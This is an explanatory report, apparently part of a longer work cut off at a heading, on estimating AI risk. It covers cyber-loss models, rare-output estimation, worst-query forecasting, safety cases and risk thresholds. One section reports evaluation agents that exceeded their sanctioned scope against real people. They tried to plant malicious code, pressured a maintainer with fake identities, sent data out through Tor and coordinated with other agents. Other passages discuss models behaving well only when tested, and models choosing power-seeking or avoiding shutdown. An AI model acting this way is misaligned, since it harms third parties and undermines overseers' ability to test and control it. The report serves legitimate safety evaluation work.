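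In every scenario, the expected yearly loss is the product of four factors. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $650,000 | 1.3 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$100 million** | **$257 million** | **2.6** |

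No factor rises by more than half, but the loss rises 2.6-fold.

The chance of success is itself a product. Murray and colleagues took the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They kept only steps that an attack needs in order to succeed, and each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. These are their initial estimates, without AI, for three steps of a ransomware attack on a small company by mid-level criminals (OC3):

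| Step | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software on the company's computers | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 75% to 95% |

Multiplying the three best guesses gives 31.5%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is lower because the full scenario has more steps. The team warned that the evidence behind all three estimates was weak.

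Splitting the steps further would make each one easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI ability. But a detailed list of routes inevitably misses some, whereas an expert who judges a whole step can allow for unlisted routes. The team therefore stopped splitting a step when they had data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed the estimates for each scenario. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities that one reviewer received. They raised the first two in the table to 85% and 90% and cut the third to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three, and for the first he suggested 60%, closer to the original 50%. However, he knew that some figures might be false, and the team presents only his comments on the false ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well he could tell true from false.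 The false figures multiply to 19%, and because their errors partly cancel, someone who checked only the product could easily have missed them.

### Asking experts what a test score means

Murray and colleagues needed evidence of what AI could add to each step. Trials that compare people with and without AI are expensive and soon out of date, and there are too few reports of AI-assisted attacks. They therefore used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

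The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and chose five that covered the range. For each of the five, they asked experts to imagine an AI system that could reliably solve that task and all easier ones, but nothing harder, and to estimate how likely attackers with this system would be to complete a given step. The small-company ransomware scenario has ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. To save time, the team left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, because AI can hardly improve them. A step at 90% can rise by at most a factor of 1.11, while a step at 50% can double.

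The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first made estimates alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters then led an online workshop where the experts discussed their disagreements. Afterward, the experts revised their estimates privately, without having to agree, and the team combined the revised estimates.

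For every quantity, the experts answered four questions:

- What is the lowest plausible value?
- What is the highest plausible value?
- What is your best guess?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The Canadian analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study had to adjust their ranges until they felt 90% sure. Under IDEA, experts choose a range first and then state their confidence in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. But a very overconfident expert can still give a range that is too narrow. The team offered simple calibration exercises but, unlike Cooke's classical model, gave every expert equal weight.

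### From ranges to a simulation

To run a simulation, the team needed a full probability distribution for each estimate. For probabilities, they used the Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1 and can lean either way. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1),

and the team chose a and b to match each expert's answers as closely as possible. For the step of gaining administrator rights, a = 3 and b = 2 would fit well. This curve puts about 5% of the probability below 25% and about 5% above 90%, and it peaks at 67%. Its mean is a/(a + b), or 60%. The mean is below the best guess of 70% because the range extends much further below the best guess than above it.

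Numbers of attackers and amounts of damage can exceed 1, so the team used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched beyond the usual range of 0 to 1. Its mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the distributions by repeated random draws. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. For the three ransomware steps, one run might draw 43%, 66% and 88%, which gives 25%, and the next might draw 71%, 52% and 91%, which gives 34%. After many runs, the results show which losses are plausible. Because each run uses one expert's answers, the simulation preserves the link between them. Froolow's survey of AI risk lost this link by mixing answers from different respondents.

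The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are about the expected yearly loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. A 10% chance that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion therefore doesn't mean a 10% chance that next year's loss will. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates risk when rare, extremely costly attacks account for much of the expected harm, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately.

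### Where AI raised the estimated losses

Murray and colleagues compared losses without AI to losses at two levels of AI ability. The first was the state of the art in October 2025, when the best systems they considered solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a future system that could reliably solve every task. They assumed that all attackers in a scenario would use AI without safeguards, and that defenders would not adapt.

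Current AI raised the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where AI can write personalised emails and research the recipients. A system that solved every task raised the estimates further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor drove the increases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts increase the risk of being caught.

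The team also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on larger targets. It found none for ransomware, where AI drew more attackers to small companies but hardly any to large ones. For infrastructure, AI drew attackers towards large facilities, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, the estimated losses fell. One reason given was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The fall was also partly an artefact of narrower ranges. In an invented example, the best guess for the damage per attack without AI is $1 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $8 million, which gives a PERT mean of $2.1 million. With AI, the best guess rises to $1.1 million, but the range narrows to between $0.8 million and $1.6 million, so the mean falls by nearly half, to $1.1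 million. The team found the same narrowing in several scenarios, so some of the estimated increases are probably too small as well.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider comparisons between scenarios more useful. But these comparisons also depend on who made the estimates.

### Human experts and simulated ones

The nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts with five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to answer as a different kind of cybersecurity specialist. The instructions in the methodology paper also tell the model that it has been overconfident in the past. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

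On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and at most 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so these differences compound. If all three were 70% lower, the estimated loss would be about 1/37 as large (0.3³). In some cases, the two groups' estimates of the increase in losses differed by more than a factor of ten.

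The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were the same language model. For some factors, they estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one, even though the more capable system could do everything the other could.

The human experts are not a reliable standard either. One estimated that a factor would be only a third as large with AI as in the baseline without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. In principle, an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should also give a wider range, but the correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one expert. The experts' estimates of quantities varied far more than their probabilities, especially for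 the most capable AI systems.

Without actual losses to compare, nobody can say which group was closer. The ranking of scenarios is therefore based almost entirely on one language model's judgement, and phishing's high rank is a hypothesis for human experts to check.

### Choosing defences and tests

Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the ratios to find what drives an increase in losses. In the invented table, the logarithms of the four ratios add up to 0.95. The chance of success contributes 0.41 of this, or 43%, and the number of attackers contributes 19%. A defender who expected this pattern would work on stopping attacks midway before trying to deter new attackers, if both cost the same.

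The team applied the same calculation to the steps within an attack. Their summary lists gaining entry, running the attackers' software, and doing the final damage as the steps where AI helps most. Their detailed results add moving between computers and gaining greater privileges. But the pattern varied between scenarios, and in some, AI lowered the chance of gaining entry.

These steps may not be the bottlenecks, meaning the steps that hold attackers back most, because AI might greatly improve a step that was already fairly easy. Murray and colleagues suggest finding bottlenecks by looking for low probabilities of success. Among the three ransomware steps, that would be running the attackers' software, at 50%. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work the methodology paper describes, instead define a bottleneck as a step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, and they measure how much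 AI reduces the resources it needs. A defender could combine these approaches by looking first at steps that used to stop many attackers and that AI makes much easier.

The results also suggest a need for a test of how well AI can deceive people, since phishing had the largest estimated increase and neither benchmark measures deception. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. Better records of these might reduce the uncertainty more than another set of programming tasks would. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about losses, so no single study is likely to be enough.

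### A network for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues start from a developer's decision instead of an attack. They want to estimate the probability that AI-enabled cyber risk has crossed a level at which the developer should, for example, pause a release or order an audit. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack, whereas Jackson and colleagues include defences among the causes.

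In this invented example, the effect is that yearly losses from online scams exceed a set limit.

| AI makes scams much more convincing | Defences improve | Chance that losses exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 10% |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI makes scams much more convincing and an independent 50% chance that defences improve. The chance of exceeding the limit is then 14.7%. If a test shows that AI does make scams much more convincing, the chance of exceeding the limit rises to 35%. A rule that requires action above 20% would then apply, unless the developer could show that defences had improved, which would lower the chance to 10%.

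The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If losses exceed the limit, the probability that AI has made scams much more convincing rises from 30% to 71%. Murray and colleagues' simpler network can't be used to calculate some updates of this kind, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

The disadvantage is that experts must supply many probabilities. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of the table, so an effect with ten causes needs 1,024 probabilities. The arrows also can't form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

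### Bands instead of points

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the 1975 reactor study, to AI. Assessors start with the AI system and examine its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has the means to do, and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from the system to possible harms and from harms back to the system, then record the risk levels in a report card. Starting with the system should make assessors less likely to miss an unfamiliar danger than starting with past attacks, as Murray and colleagues mostly do.

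Assessors place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. According to Murray and colleagues, the bands are wide enough to cover orders of magnitude, which avoids the false precision of a single figure. But a wide range may not settle a decision, and multiplying two bands widens it further. If the likelihood is between 1% and 10% and the damage is between $1 billion and $10 billion, the expected loss is between $10 million and $1 billion. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the risk from one a thousand times smaller.

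### Weaknesses of all three designs

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a workshop with 22 experts where researchers behind all three designs discussed the designs' shortcomings. One problem was dependence between factors. A risk model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated, which is 10 pairs for five factors and 45 for ten. Most current risk models assume no correlations. This is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others.

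Murray and colleagues address part of this problem by fixing the AI system's test score before asking for estimates. But they do not model the link between the number of attackers and their success rate, although easier attacks should attract more people. If the two tend to be high together, multiplying their averages understates the expected number of successful attacks, just as mixing respondents probably lowered the average in Froolow's survey.

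Estimating every correlation would take even more expert time. Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, and modelling one scenario can already take them up to a month of part-time work. Participants disagreed about whether superforecasters could replace them on technical questions. Simulated experts would take up little of their time, but asking a language model how dangerous language models are risks circularity. A future system might have reasons to understate the danger, and policymakers might not trust its answers anyway.

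The loss data are poor too. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and records of software flaws usually don't show whether an attacker used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of attackers' work, it will also get harder to observe the baseline of how well they would do without it.

Participants also pointed out that a few scenarios cover only part of the possible harm, so many of these estimates may effectively be lower bounds. Murray and colleagues' total is not necessarily a lower bound. It is too low in that it omits most types of attack, but the losses in each scenario are too high because they assume that every attacker has unrestricted AI and that defenders never adapt.

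The workshop's main remedy was to build several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give estimates of yearly losses that differ tenfold but still show the same one of three defences reducing losses most, and a defender could act on that. Matching results are less reassuring if the models use the same weak data or the same simulated experts.

### Outdated scores and untested predictions

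The October 2025 scores are now a year old. On Cybench, the best result that Murray and colleagues cite rose from about 20% in February 2025 to 55% in October. At that pace, AI systems would have solved every task by about August 2026. Progress may have slowed on the hardest tasks, but participants in the 2026 workshop listed concerns that included benchmark saturation, where the best systems score close to the maximum. The estimates for a system that solves every task are therefore probably a better guide to 2026 than those labelled "state of the art", at least for factors that depend on Cybench. BountyBench was much further from saturation, with a best score of 12.5%.

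Once AI systems solve every task, their scores stop rising, and so do the estimated losses, even if the systems become more capable. The experts would then have to start again with harder tests.

No one has yet shown that these estimates match real losses. Jackson and colleagues say that AI risk models have not been checked against outcomes, as insurers' flood models are. They suggest testing parts of a risk model against trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. Experts' estimates can be far from the results of such trials, as the panel's forecasts for the 2025 biology trial were.

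Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials of this kind. They also make a prediction that security companies could check against real attacks. In one of their ransomware scenarios, AI systems that solve all of BountyBench lead each criminal group to carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. Companies that track these groups should be able to see the increase. If they don't, the estimates for that scenario are probably wrong. An increase would not necessarily be due to AI, because criminals' methods and ransom payments also change from year to year.

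## Bounding rare failures by testing AI systems

Nobody has checked the cyber estimates against real losses, but developers can test an AI system directly by running it many times and counting its harmful actions. If a developer completes 300 runs without a failure, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

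Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a thousand test queries produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, which allows up to three million failures in a billion queries.

### Ten failures in 122 runs

When some test runs fail, the number of failures gives both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate, at a chosen confidence level. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published such a count in summer 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The agents also had real internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, they used that access to take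 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of 8.2%. At a true rate of 4.0%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of ten or more failures, and at 14.6%, only a 2.5% chance of ten or fewer. The 95% interval therefore runs from 4.0% to 14.6%.

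This calculation treats the runs as repetitions of one experiment, but they involved seven models. AISI gives enough detail to separate the two models that failed, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | 95% interval or bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
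| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 6.6% |
| **All seven** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **4% to 15%** |

The pooled failure rate of 8% is too low for Mythos 5, whose whole interval lies above it. The pooled rate also depends on how many runs each model had. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have failed at that model's observed rate. The five models without failures had only about nine runs each. Nine runs without a failure give an upper bound of 28% on the failure rate, so these results are weak evidence that the five models rarely fail.

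Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so one failure could lead to others.

The figures also apply only to this test. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that the agent had to go beyond its intended scope to solve the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

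A count of failures also depends on someone looking for them. AISI discovered the problem when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It then reviewed all 122 runs and is now checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. An earlier test with no reported failures can't be counted as failure-free until someone has checked it.

### Outputs too rare to sample

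Some failures would be unacceptable even once, so they need to be far too rare for a test like AISI's to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm. Suppose a second program, C, can recognise such suggestions. The problem is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1) for inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

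where M(x) is the assistant's suggestion for input x, and C gives 1 for a catastrophic suggestion and 0 otherwise.

Developers usually search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and then train the model not to fail on them. But a search that finds nothing does not show how rare such inputs are. A million random inputs would almost certainly cause no catastrophe whether the probability per input was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

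Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of this problem where they could check the answers, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. Such models read text as tokens (words or parts of words) and score every possible next token. The rare event was a chosen token getting the highest score on a random input, such as a string of Spanish tokens or Python code.

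To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. An event at the bottom of that range would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured probabilities there are rough. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

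Two of their methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event common, then corrects for the change. Each sampled input x that triggers the event counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one.

For example, suppose the event occurs only when the input contains a phrase that normally appears in one in a million inputs. A tester draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution where the phrase appears a tenth of the time, and sees the event 100 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would have needed millions of inputs.

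The simpler of the two methods adjusted the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target's score on average. The other method changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The simpler method worked better on smaller models, and the random walk worked better on larger ones.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which runs a model on ordinary inputs and records either its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or its final scores. It then fits a distribution to these values and estimates the event's probability from the tail, so it does not have to find an input that causes the event.

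The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. If the parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so 65,000 recordings yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

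Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4, so underestimates cost more. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

This ranking relies on information that nobody would have in practice. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, which would wrongly suggest that these tokens can't occur. QLD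 avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one activation in ten passes each stage, eight stages correspond to a probability of one in 100 million, but each stage needs only a modest sample. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the activations did not always follow the type of distribution the method assumes.

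The best method depends on how bad each kind of error is. When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that people assessing catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate. But QLD's tendency to overestimate on these models does not guarantee that its estimates will be upper bounds for other models.

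These experiments all concern a single output token, which a developer could simply block. Parulekar and Liu describe other work from 2026 that covers longer outputs. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They sample answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweight them, which takes far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. Dorman and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events in whole texts.

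The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its essay that it had not yet beaten importance sampling. It still prefers methods that do not have to find a failure, because finding one may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

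### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use a small sample of queries to forecast how a model will respond to the worst query in a much larger set. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that sending it once produces the harmful behaviour. If a model complies with a request once in 10,000 tries, the elicitation probability is 0.01%, and a tester who sent the query only once would almost certainly record it as safe.

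Small elicitation probabilities can add up to a large risk. If users send 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest of a great many independent draws follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for a score s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with the elicitation probability p. The chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds a high value s is

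1 − exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(s − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants that set its position and spread. The worst of n queries should have roughly the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting the chance to 1/n gives

s = μ + β ln n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the worst score by the same amount, and so multiplies −ln p by a constant factor, which is one half in this invented example.

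| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have data for the first two rows and extrapolate the rest. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample. They justify the Gumbel pattern by analogy with how language models' errors fall as training increases, so whether the line continues has to be tested.

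To test the method, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each query, they measured the probability that a Claude model would give one specific harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for much larger sets. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in a sample. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

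| Forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 240-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20-fold | 330-fold |

The top-ten method is clearly better, but a 50-fold error is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of its worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Using 1,000 queries instead of 100 cut the typical error factor to about a fifth.

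The worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low no more than 5% of the time. The forecasts are therefore point estimates, and a developer who needs a bound would have to add a margin to them. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty ranges to future work.

The method did better in a smaller, more realistic experiment that counted any answer containing key information as harmful, with a typical error of only 1.5-fold. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, depending on the developer's instructions. Forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need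 a forecast.

Each forecast covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the sample. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion would go a thousand times further.

### From the test to deployment

All of these methods assume that deployment resembles the test. There are at least four reasons why it might not.

A model's failure rate can rise after testing if users send different inputs from those in the test. Suppose a model always fails on a certain type of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test inputs. A developer who runs 300 tests has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. If users then discover that type of input and it grows to 5% of what they send, the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 5%. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

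A bound from testing can still give a bound in deployment if the shift between the two is limited. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the rate in the test. Here K is 500, so the 1% bound from 300 runs without a failure becomes 500%, which is useless. Keeping the failure rate in deployment below 1% would require a test bound of 1 in 50,000, or about 150,000 runs without a failure. This is one reason to want estimates of very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on inputs so varied that anything a user might send has at least some chance of appearing.

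A model might behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. If it behaved well in 99.9% of test runs, it would have a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, and it could still fail every time in deployment. The Alignment Research Center hopes to catch such a model through the rare tests it fails to recognise. Its estimates of how often a model causes harm would not have to be precise, because a model that deliberately causes harm when it sees an opportunity should do so far more often than one that causes harm only by accident.

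A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic reports that in four incidents during its own cybersecurity evaluations, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Some of their actions might have been acceptable in a simulation. AISI does not yet know when its agents treated their targets as real, so the failure rate it measured could be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

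**Many agents acting together.** A bound from separate runs does not cover what agents do when they can communicate. In the July 2026 AISI incident, for example, agents in supposedly separate runs shared accounts and instructions through a public website. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful shortcut. If they work alone, one agent will use it on average. If they can share what they find, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and then all 1,000 could use it. To measure this risk, testers would have to count each group of agents as one trial, so 300 runs by groups of 1,000 would count as only 300 trials.

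**Changes after testing.** Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and change their instructions. A bound applies to the version they tested, and earlier runs without failures count for a new version only if there is a good argument that the change doesn't matter. AISI had allowed open internet access in its cyber tests because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It says it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

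Continued measurement after release can reduce some of these problems. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries, which would show how close a model is to failing and let developers update the forecast as usage changes.

### Confidence in a safety case

A developer needs an argument to get from test results to a release decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims and their evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose assigning a probability to each part. In their example, the main claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" rests on the claims that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

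Their figure measures confidence in the argument, which is separate from any probability stated in the claim itself. Ord and colleagues drew the same distinction for collider safety reports. A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim, such as that the chance of losses above a certain amount is below 1%, than in the claim that there is no risk.

Barrett and colleagues use an existing framework, Assurance 2.0, and try two ways of combining the probabilities. The first multiplies them, assuming that the parts are independent. The second adds up the doubts, so seven parts with a 1% doubt each leave an overall doubt of at most 7%, even if the parts are not independent.

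They applied both methods to a fragment of the cyber argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every part (0.993⁷ = 0.952). With 95% confidence in each part, the product is only 70%. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and the product for 100 parts at 99.3% each would be about 50%.

More testing can provide only some of this confidence. Raising the confidence that a failure rate is below 1% from 95% to 99.3% takes about 490 runs without a failure instead of 300, though treating that confidence level as a probability still requires a prior. No number of runs can show that the tests cover every realistic attack, or that the model did not recognise that it was being tested. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% confidence to be very hard to reach for claims that depend on judgements about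 the future.

The requirement is less strict if several independent arguments support the same claim, as with the backup arguments for the Large Hadron Collider. Barrett and colleagues did not test this structure on their example, and the arguments might depend on the same tests.

To estimate the probabilities for each part, they tried a Delphi process in which language models play all the experts, because others can repeat it and read the reasoning. But this process has the same weaknesses as the simulated experts in the cyber estimates. Barrett and colleagues themselves found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence.

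They found the process more useful for improving the safety case. It encourages critics, including some from outside the company, to look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt the argument. The developer then ranks these by how likely each is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. For example, if critics think there is a 20% chance that a model recognised its tests, confidence in an argument that depends on those tests can be at most 80%, and another thousand clean runs would not raise that limit.

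## Risk thresholds in AI law and company frameworks

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. A risk threshold is a level of risk at which a company or regulator must act. Aviation regulators, for example, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe what a system can do, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known virus.

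Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds with capability thresholds. One of their example risk thresholds limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Risk thresholds are more principled, because a capability matters only if it leads to harm. But developers can test for capabilities, while nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

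### From a tolerated risk to a permitted uplift

The step from one threshold to the other takes some arithmetic. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single site. Suppose a regulator applies the same limit to the risk that one AI system adds through terrorist attacks of that size. Let B be the annual risk of such an attack without the system, U the factor by which the system multiplies it, and T the tolerated addition. Then

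B(U − 1) ≤ T, so U ≤ 1 + T/B.

The last column of the table assumes that safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting any help, which lets the developer replace T with 10T. The baseline risks are invented.

| Annual risk without AI (B) | Permitted uplift without safeguards | Permitted uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 11 |
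| 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 41 |

In the third row, without safeguards, a system that would also lead 25% more people to try may raise their chance of success by a factor of at most 2/1.25, or 1.6. For novices who succeed 5% of the time without AI, that means a rise to at most 8%. The developer can then find the test score at which novices would reach 8% and use it as the capability threshold.

Checking compliance would be hard. The 2025 biology trial with 153 novices put an upper bound of 2.62 on the increase in success, so even a trial that found no benefit from AI could not rule out an uplift of 1.6 or more. With safeguards, the limit on success would be 8.8 (11/1.25), and a trial of that size could show that novices were well below it.

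The limit also applies to each system separately, so ten companies that each used their full allowance could together add a risk of 1 in 500 per year.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. It judged that biological risk would stay acceptable with an uplift of up to 2.8-fold, and that an uplift of 5-fold or more would add significant risk. In a trial, people who wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% with the model and 25% with only the internet, a 2.53-fold difference. That is below the 2.8-fold limit, but the ratio would have exceeded it if the internet group had scored 22%. By the formula, the limit allows an added risk of up to 1.8 times the baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to judge whether the limit is strict.

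### What California and the EU require

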